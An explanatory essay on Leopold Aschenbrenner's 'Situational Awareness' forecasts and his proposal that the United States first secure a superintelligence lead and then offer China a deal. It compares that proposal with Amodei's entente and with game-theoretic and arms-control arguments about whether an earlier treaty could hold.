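# Lead First, Deal Later: Situational Awareness on Bargaining with China over Superintelligence

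## What is Situational Awareness, and what future does it forecast?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He published it online in June 2024. He forecasts that AI will overtake the best human minds by about 2030, and that whichever country controls such AI will have overwhelming military power. He wants that country to be the United States, at the head of an alliance of democracies. He writes that once it is clear the United States will win, it should offer China a deal in which the United States leaves China alone and shares the benefits, and China accepts limits on what it builds.

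Aschenbrenner, who is German, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and later worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. The next year he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which researched how to steer and control AI systems far smarter than any person. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information.

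Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. Aschenbrenner says that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security, that he had shown it to three outside researchers for comment, and that people at OpenAI did this all the time. He says he was really fired for a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its most valuable secrets. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The memo's concern about theft also appears in the essays, where Chinese theft is one of the main ways the United States could lose its lead.

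Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essays. It invests in companies that stand to gain from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that the fund grew to $45 billion on heavily leveraged bets and then nearly collapsed in July 2026, when AI shares slumped and its banks demanded more collateral. It sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel and survived with about $10 billion. Even so, it was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Aschenbrenner profits when investors adopt his view of AI, which is a reason to check his numbers. The fund's performance has no bearing on whether his advice about China is sound.

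The essays were long and technical, but technology founders and investors passed them around, Ivanka Trump praised them on social media, and they circulated among policymakers and national security officials. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman he thought some general would read them and decide to act. Others were less impressed. One specialist in AI governance described the essays as the common wisdom of the leading AI companies, very well packaged. Some researchers who work on preventing AI catastrophes agreed with most of the predictions and were glad to see them amplified, while others thought Aschenbrenner had sold out, or that talk of a race with China would help to start one.

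In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, proposed something very similar: a government AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). It was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk. The timing suggests, but doesn't show, that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner. People in Silicon Valley had been discussing such a project for years, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure one, credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

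### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Some writers define the term more loosely than others, and a looser definition leads to an earlier forecast date. Aschenbrenner pictures a "drop-in remote worker," a system that a company could assign to any job done at a computer, including AI research.

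*Superintelligence* is AI much smarter than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some sources abbreviate it to ASI.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that follows once AI systems do AI research themselves. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes several versions of this loop, including the classic one, in which AI writes better AI software, and another in which AI designs better chips. Aschenbrenner relies on the software loop, which needs no new factories and so could run fastest.

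As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They are still short of AGI as defined above. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its best public model did work at least as good as a human professional's on 41.3% of the real paid freelance projects in one test.

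### The forecast, year by year

Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI by extending trend lines. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power behind the leading AI systems and the efficiency of their algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Together, they give about a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", removing limitations that keep a system from using abilities it already has, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer.

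*Situational Awareness* compares OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler in its writing ability, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. It argues that four more years of the same trends should bring another jump of about that size, and so calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* points out a weakness in this argument, which measures general intelligence by success on things like exams and programming problems. A system might do very well on those while lacking much of what people mean by intelligence.

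The later dates come mostly from the chapter *IV. The Project*, named after his term for a government-led effort to build superintelligence.

| When | What Aschenbrenner expected in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI outpaces many college graduates |
| 2026/27 | Washington seriously considers a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| Around 2027 | AGI |
| 2027/28 | Some form of US government AGI project |
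| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | The whole present US arsenal is probably obsolete |

The government project need not mean nationalisation. Aschenbrenner thinks the government's relationship with the AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, with the companies merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of the predictions he attached dates to, rates them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

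The step from AGI to superintelligence is the boldest in the table, and he defends it at length in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects the world's AI companies to own tens of millions of advanced chips by 2027. Once an AI system can do an AI researcher's job, those chips could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, day and night, and soon at ten times human speed or more. A leading company in 2024 had a few hundred researchers. If this new workforce made algorithms improve only ten times as fast as before, a decade of progress would fit into a year. At the earlier rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress comes to five orders of magnitude, or a hundred-thousandfold gain in efficiency. That is about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from AGI.

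Aschenbrenner expects AI research to go only ten times as fast with hundreds of thousands of times as many researchers, because research requires experiments on chips and the new researchers would have no more chips than the old ones. He considers this the most important obstacle. He reports a good version of the objection from a friend, James Bradbury: universities employ tens of thousands of AI researchers, yet they contribute little to the most advanced systems, apparently for lack of chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics were working on other problems and didn't know the companies' unpublished methods, whereas automated researchers would have read everything, would make few programming errors and would waste few experiments. This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for the factor of ten is thin. It consists largely of his own judgment and of colleagues' estimates that avoiding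 mistakes and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

He also has to account for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out, and he does so with what he calls napkin math. Over four years algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a tenfold increase in effort produces a hundredfold improvement, and each improvement allows more automated effort, the process can sustain itself. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to the added researchers. By his own figures, the computing power behind the leading systems also grew about a hundredfold in those four years, and in an intelligence explosion lasting a few months the stock of chips would hardly grow. He also argues that even if the process fizzles out, so large a one-time increase in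 research effort could still produce a burst of progress of several orders of magnitude.

Aschenbrenner concedes some of this. He rules out an overnight explosion, and he allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may take a year or two longer to automate. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27, three or more in 2027/28, and ten or more in 2028/29. He expects the step from fully automated research to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, possibly only months and at most a few years. Much of what he recommends about China depends on that speed, because a head start of a few months matters far more if AI improves a hundred-thousandfold in a year than if it improves gradually.

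### Nuclear deterrence and preventive attack

China has nuclear weapons, which would ordinarily prevent another country from dictating terms to it. Under *nuclear deterrence*, a state is safe from attack if enough of its weapons would survive even the worst first strike to do unbearable damage to the attacker in return. Deterrence therefore depends on how many weapons would survive, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks. When two rivals both have such forces, neither can gain by striking first.

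Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country disarm a nuclear rival without suffering serious losses itself. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter on competition with China, he imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sneak in and sabotage launchers, and robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much, because the AI would fit decades of military research into that time.

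These are sketches without engineering estimates for any of the weapons, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of the science or how much friction would slow things down. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and to disarm a country that does, an attacker must find very nearly all of them. Still, a serious chance that its deterrent will fail may be enough to frighten a government.

A frightened government may consider a *preventive attack*, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A standard example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, but Israel feared what it might do years later. Many writers on AI call this preemption, but strictly, preemption means striking an enemy who is about to strike. The difference matters because a preventive attack can come while the rival is doing nothing more threatening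 than building. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that as the race nears its end, there will be a big incentive to disable the other side's computing centres before that side has turned its superintelligence into weapons and defences.

Aschenbrenner thinks the years just before superintelligence will be the most dangerous, and his plan has the United States pulling ahead during those years with no agreement yet in place. He accepts that risk because he doubts that any earlier agreement would hold. Others think the risk is too great, or that a promise from a country that has already won would be worth very little to the loser. The disagreement is over whether the strongest AI power should bargain before or after it has won.

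## What are the steps of the sequence, and what would each side give and get?

Aschenbrenner never lists the steps of his plan in one place. They come from two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, one on competition with China and one on the Project, and in order they run roughly like this:

1. Secure the American AI companies against Chinese spies.
2. Merge Western efforts into the Project.
3. Form an alliance of democracies around it.
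4. Reach a lead over China of about two years.
5. Spend part of that lead on safety.
6. Offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win".
7. Enforce rules against the spread of superintelligence on the rest of the world.

The steps overlap. For example, Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence without the government's help, so he doesn't expect the companies to be secure until the Project is under way.

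### From securing the companies to a two-year lead

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner warned that the companies could leak the breakthroughs behind AGI within 12 to 24 months. China could steal the research ideas or the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights has the system. That month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies could start by copying trading firms, which keep secrets for years even though a rival could learn them in an hour's phone call. He thinks much more is necessary against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Researchers would have to work in government-secured rooms, and the computers would have to be kept offline on what amounts to a military base.

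The joint venture Aschenbrenner has in mind for the Project would also include the cloud-computing companies. He expects a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and use a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He told Patel it would look more like Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the US government backed private firms to develop Covid vaccines, than like the Manhattan Project. He also wants more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, since even the Vice President didn't know about it. Congress would appropriate the money, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The government would keep the military uses for itself. Once the danger had passed, the companies would sell civilian products, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner.

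Patel doubted that merging several complicated research programmes would speed anything up. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, which was messy but worked. Google already owned both labs, so the precedent is weak. Patel also asked what good it would do to beat a top-down authoritarian system by giving the most important technology to a top-down government. Aschenbrenner answered that courts, Congress and the constitution have restrained the American military for over 200 years, and that nothing comparable would restrain a chief executive who had superintelligence.

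The merger matters for the deal with China because two or three competing companies would find it hard to slow down together, and none of them could promise anything on behalf of the United States. With a single project, Washington could decide when to slow down and would have something to bargain with.

Aschenbrenner models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because DeepMind is based in London, Japan and South Korea because they help make chips, and NATO countries and other democracies for their industry. He expects the allies to act as a check on how the United States uses superintelligence. If he means to copy the consent clause,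 each ally could veto offensive use, which is a large concession for a country that expects to dominate. The Quebec Agreement also shows how fragile a secret promise can be, since Congress didn't know about it when it passed a law in 1946 that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain.

Aschenbrenner wants a *healthy lead* of about two years. He told Patel that American companies would have roughly that much if they protected their secrets, and that even six months or a year would make a huge difference. The Project would use part of the lead for safety. It might pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making sure people can control it. If China kept going during a six-month pause, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how much of its lead the United States can use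 up before its victory stops being clear and the offer to China loses its force.

### Two offers that are easy to confuse

In its chapter on China, *Situational Awareness* proposes making an offer to "China and other adversaries" once they can see that they have lost. The offer is meant to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attempt to sabotage the Western effort. The chapter on the Project proposes a more general offer to a broad group of countries, including dictatorships, to give them less reason to start their own projects.

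| | The offer to China | The general offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | China and other adversaries | A broad group of countries, including non-democracies |
| When | Once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win" | No fixed time |
| What the United States gives | Noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits | A share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them |
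| What the other side gives | Acceptance of nonproliferation and safety norms, with no details | No superintelligence projects of its own, safety commitments on the AI it deploys, and limits on civilian uses that could also serve military ends |
| What it should achieve | No standoff, no last-ditch attack, and some stability afterwards | Fewer arms races and a broad coalition led by the United States |
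| Nuclear model | None named for the offer itself | Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT |

Atoms for Peace was an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner cites this history as proof that American leadership can produce a nonproliferation regime. However, he connects these institutions only to the general offer.

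He was less careful in conversation with Patel, where he described the deal with China as "an Atoms for Peace arrangement" and about twenty minutes later used the same name for an offer to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. He also added several terms to the deal with China. The United States would promise not to use superintelligence against China, and China could do what it wanted and would get its "slice of the galaxy". He meant real galaxies, which he thinks a civilisation with superintelligence could eventually reach. The two sides would also agree on "some ratio of compute [computing power] that you're allowed to have".

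The ratio could change what China gives up. Under the general offer, a country renounces superintelligence altogether. If China kept a permitted share of the world's computing power, it might still build advanced AI of its own, some way behind the American systems. Aschenbrenner doesn't say whether he would allow that. China's government would presumably care a great deal whether the deal made it a junior AI power or only a customer.

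The interview also suggests that the general offer would go out well before the United States has won. Aschenbrenner said that both the alliance of democracies and the broader coalition should form "on the road to AGI". The Emirates, for example, could have AI products and the previous generation of models. On that schedule, much of the world might already have accepted American terms before China was offered any.

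### What the terms leave open

Someone has to decide that the United States is clearly going to win, and Aschenbrenner doesn't say who. He told Patel that it must be clear to both governments. But most of the evidence would be inside a secret American project, and to convince Beijing, Washington might have to reveal capabilities it was trying to hide. If Beijing remained unconvinced, it would have no reason to think a deal was its only option.

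Taiwan is the hardest case for the promise of noninterference. Beijing considers the island an internal Chinese matter, while Aschenbrenner considers it a free nation that China wants to crush. The United States also depends on the chips made there. Aschenbrenner discusses a possible invasion in the essays and with Patel, but he never says whether the deal would protect the island. The United States could make a narrower promise not to attack China or undermine its government, but that would leave the dispute over Taiwan unresolved.

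Noninterference also fits badly with one of his main reasons for wanting to win. He fears that superintelligence would let a dictator rule permanently, using robot police and AI that watches every citizen for signs of dissent. Yet his deal would leave the Chinese Communist Party in power and give it a share of the technology. If police robots count as a peaceful benefit, the United States would be helping to build what he fears. If they don't, someone would have to check how China uses the technology at home, and Beijing would probably call that interference.

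Aschenbrenner says almost nothing about inspection. To enforce a ratio, each side needs to know how much computing power the other has, so China would have to be able to check American data centres, and the US Chinese ones. He suggested to Patel that "opposing AIs" could enforce the limit. This seems to mean that each side's systems would watch the other's, but China's would be weaker by design, and it isn't obvious that they could catch the American ones cheating.

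Aschenbrenner doesn't say exactly what would happen if China refused, because he assumes it will see that it has no alternative. But he writes that the United States should enforce nonproliferation if necessary, and he told Patel that it needs to be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project". Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. China might therefore face sabotage if it refused the offer, and possibly even before receiving it.

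### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner presents the Project more as a prediction than a recommendation. He expects that once officials see superintelligence as a decisive weapon, they will not leave it to a start-up, whether or not government control turns out well. He thinks the Project is better than the alternatives, though he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about it. He wants the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion so that there are still secrets to protect.

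Aschenbrenner's order, in which the lead comes before the deal, is advice. He introduced it to Patel with "Here's what we should do", and he prefers it because he thinks either side could too easily break an agreement made while the race was close. The advice could be right even if the Project never appears, as long as the United States got its lead some other way. The Project could also appear without a deal, since nothing in its design commits a government that built superintelligence for military reasons to offer China anything.

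### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar plan, which he called an *entente*, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to those that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei, too, compares this to Atoms for Peace. The physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks the plan is a delusion, quotes its central passage in *The Hopium Wars*.

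Aschenbrenner would make China a separate offer at a single moment near the end of the race. Amodei would bring the rest of the world into a coalition a few countries at a time, leaving the worst adversaries increasingly isolated until they were better off taking the same bargain as everyone else. Amodei's plan doesn't depend on anyone recognising the moment of victory, but it gives China a long time to watch the coalition grow and to respond.

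The two men would also set different conditions for China. Aschenbrenner would leave its political system alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that members of the coalition should have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but wants the democracies to contain and outcompete any regimes that stay outside. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. The Chinese Communist Party probably could not accept those conditions without changing how it governs. Aschenbrenner's offer is easier for Beijing to accept, but mostly because he asks for nothing on behalf of the people who live under the party.

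Amodei's plan has no equivalent of the Project. He would leave AI development with the companies, have independent testers check the most powerful systems, and let the government block any that prove too dangerous, roughly as it does with aircraft. He shares Aschenbrenner's view that safety requires a lead. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that democracies had to stay ahead partly because they would otherwise be stuck in a race. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that America and its allies already have a strong position and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

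The two men's agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation, because they belong to the same small circle. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is Amodei's chief of staff. Aschenbrenner has lately drawn more attention as an investor. In December 2026 The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* used his latest letter to show how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street think. The essays and the Patel interview, both from June 2024, still appear to be his fullest account of the deal with China.

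In January 2026, Amodei was generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, though he thought countries might manage to agree on preventing biological attacks. But in September he argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. OpenAI's chief executive also wanted the US and China to pace AI development, but neither President Trump nor President Xi seemed interested, according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

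In December Amodei said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He called the chances "very low" but said "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Aschenbrenner's sequence does not allow for such an attempt before the United States is clearly winning. Even Amodei doubts that a halt would last. He would rather slow AI down through national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (training one AI system on the outputs of a stronger one), according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*.

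## Would an agreement made before anyone leads collapse?

Aschenbrenner would wait to bargain because he expects any earlier agreement to collapse. In *Situational Awareness* he calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and China would sign one only if both believed that superintelligence was coming and could be disastrous. But a government that believes this, he argues, will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake, and that a country a few months behind may never catch up. Both countries would therefore have a reason to cheat.

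### The breakout argument

Situational Awareness warns of *breakout*, in which a government leaves or cheats on an agreement and uses a crash programme to win a large advantage before others can respond. A government might break out to dominate the others, or only because it suspects that they are about to break out themselves, so two governments that would prefer to stop could still end up racing.

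The intelligence explosion he forecasts makes the temptation much greater. At the earlier rate of progress, half an order of magnitude a year, a country with a secret three-month head start would have algorithms about a third more efficient than its rival's. If a decade of progress fits into one year, the same head start would make them about 18 times more efficient. Inspectors who took three months to find a violation might well be too late.

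Aschenbrenner limits the claim to a tight race, "at least in the early phase around superintelligence", and he calls the odds of a good enough treaty slim, not zero. He also points to the record of climate treaties, since he thinks climate is a dramatically easier problem. The comparison is loose because a country that breaks a climate treaty saves money and most of the harm falls on others, whereas a country that builds superintelligence recklessly could be among the first victims.

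In a footnote he explains why the arms control of the 1980s doesn't contradict his argument. Those agreements cut the superpowers' arsenals substantially but left each side with thousands of warheads. If one had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have retaliated and destroyed it, and a smaller country with its first few bombs couldn't have overpowered either. Cheating would have gained little, so the arrangement was stable. If nobody had any warheads, the first country to build a few hundred could dictate terms to the rest. He thinks fast technical change is destabilising in the same way, because a treaty-breaker can turn a small head start into overwhelming superiority. A ban on superintelligence would set the limit at zero during a period of very fast change, so it would be unstable for both reasons.

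The point about zero is sound. Coe and Vaynman (2019) reach it independently in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where they argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on a limit of zero shifts the balance of power more.

His historical example supports his case less well. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the great powers' largest warships, as a case of disarmament that made a fast-changing situation less stable. Coe and Vaynman find that this treaty and its successor, the London treaty of 1930, held down spending on big warships for over a decade. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and nobody needed inspections. The same governments never agreed to limit armies or air forces, and competition in those continued. Conscription could expand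 an army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. The naval treaties worked for as long as they did because cheating was slow and easy to see, though naval competition resumed in the mid-1930s and the treaties did not prevent a world war. Whether an agreement on superintelligence would hold therefore depends largely on whether a project would be slow and visible, like building a battleship, or could be switched quickly from civilian work, like an aircraft factory.

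### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premises but draw the opposite conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would bring a *decisive military advantage*, meaning superiority so great that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist or retaliate effectively. They also grant that governments are rational, know what is at stake and care most about survival. They argue that these premises make racing extremely dangerous even for a country that wins. A rival may attack the project before it is finished. The builders may lose control of the system, especially if its abilities grow very fast, and the same rapid growth would make the advantage decisive. The few people in charge of the system would also have as great an advantage over Congress and the courts as over China.

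People who think a race is inevitable usually picture a *prisoner's dilemma*. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* (also called a stag hunt), in which each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else but will race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

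| Payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

The table in *The Manhattan Trap* has the 2 and the 0 reversed. In the printed version, a country would do better by holding back even when its rival raced, which contradicts the paper's own definition of a trust dilemma. The table above corrects the error.

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. On average, holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9. With these payoffs, a country should keep the agreement even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, which is why Katzke and Futerman believe imperfect verification would be enough.

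But the payoffs are only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman have to show that a country that raced alone would end up worse off than if nobody had raced. Showing that a race would be terrible for both countries isn't enough, because that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects American superintelligence to protect freedom and make the country rich might value racing alone at 12. Racing then beats holding back whether the rival holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement would collapse even if each country trusted the other to hold back.

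The danger to a lone racer can change it back. If racing alone is worth 12 when it goes well and 0 when it ends in disaster, a one-in-six chance of disaster brings its average value down to 10, the same as mutual restraint. At any higher risk, restraint is stable again, provided each side trusts the other enough. The trust required can be far more than 1/9:

| Value of racing alone | Which game | How likely must the rival's restraint be? |
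|---|---|---|
| 2, as in *The Manhattan Trap* | Trust dilemma | Over 11% |
| 12, with a 25% risk of disaster | Trust dilemma | Over 50% |
| 12, with a 20% risk of disaster | Trust dilemma | Over 71% |
| 12, with a 10% risk of disaster | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether a treaty is possible because one puts the risk of losing control at 10% and the other at 25%. Katzke and Futerman argue only that this risk rises if superintelligence arrives fast enough to be decisive. They take no position on how high it is, so their argument, though reasonable, doesn't establish that the risk is above the threshold. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a comfortable lead could slow down and make its systems safer. If he is right, racing alone is less dangerous, which makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

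*The Manhattan Trap* itself gives an example in which the United States races to build superintelligence. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It builds because that seems less risky. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show that a danger to all humanity doesn't automatically stop a government that puts its own survival first. They reply that both countries would still prefer that nobody built superintelligence, so each would abstain if it could trust the other. In this example, however, the United States has to be more than 90% sure that China will abstain before abstaining is the safer choice, so an agreement would have to provide a lot of reassurance.

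The model also treats each country as a single actor that wants to survive, but the people who decide may value winning more than their citizens do. For citizens, the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman warn about is a drawback of winning, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit. An ambitious leader could then be in a prisoner's dilemma while the public was in a trust dilemma. Leaders would still have some reason for restraint, because war and loss of control would threaten them too. But a government can't predict what its rival will do from what would be good for the rival's population. Even a government that thinks superintelligence is far too dangerous to build may race if it believes the other side's leaders are less worried.

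### What each side would have to reveal

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise could change a country's incentives when its survival is at stake. They rely on verification, the means by which each country checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman explain why this is often the hardest part. They model a deal between a country that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If arming costs nothing, the deal holds without inspections as long as

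[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the watching country detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is how much more the two countries get with a deal than without one, and *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being caught. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose, and the right side is what it stands to gain. As in the breakout argument, a larger gain from cheating requires better monitoring. If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 10 and *G* is 50, the watching country has to catch at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If *G* rises to 80, it has to catch at least 78%.

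Yet Coe and Vaynman also derive a result that counts strongly against Aschenbrenner. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, even if the cheat could quickly gain a decisive weapon and the victim could respond only slowly. A country could pursue that weapon just as quickly without a deal. With good enough monitoring, the victim would detect the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. The deal would therefore leave it no worse off, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

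This assumes that a country is no weaker for having kept its side of the bargain, which is doubtful for superintelligence. If the United States gave up a growing lead to honour an agreement and China then broke the agreement, the United States would start the new race in a worse position than if it had never stopped. A country level with or behind its rival has less to lose this way.

In practice, inspections always reveal something else, and Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Under what they call the *transparency-security tradeoff*, monitoring must show enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side attack. Their starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office responsible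 for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. He feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Better inspection methods can sometimes ease the tradeoff. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed that the superpowers inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections at home. A later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

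### Would a superintelligence project be easy to recognise?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) examine how two properties of technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn. They studied 24 technologies and found that countries almost never managed to control those that were both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, such as cyber weapons and military drones. They expect AI to fall into this "dead zone" and conclude that attempts to control it face insurmountable challenges.

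Katzke and Futerman apply the same framework and reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They agree that a treaty on military AI in general would probably fail. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which foreign intelligence services could recognise, and that no economy can depend on a technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), they add that spies could also watch electricity use and the movements of leading researchers.

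A very large data centre is probably hard to hide, but it is much less clear that anyone could tell what it was for. Companies improve commercial AI step by step, and each step towards superintelligence may also be a better product that runs on the same chips in the same buildings. By the time anyone is close to superintelligence, much of the economy may rely on slightly weaker systems. A treaty can avoid judging intentions by banning all training above a certain amount of computing power. That makes a violation much easier to define, but it also prohibits a lot of ordinary commercial work, so countries would have to give up more to sign.

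Inspectors would still need access to places that governments want to keep secret. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that countries may have many AI chips in military data centres and may refuse to let foreigners in. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training clusters away from military systems, which would help with declared sites but wouldn't prove that an uninspected base held no AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give inspectors only the information they needed, without revealing military secrets on the chips, but it describes the science of AI verification as being at an early stage.

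How much of this risk governments will take may depend on politics. In a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible by making a rival's future behaviour uncertain. Countries that had always expected deception may then risk an agreement with intensive inspections. If she is right, mistrust between Washington and Beijing doesn't rule out a strict treaty, though it might have to wait for that kind of political change.

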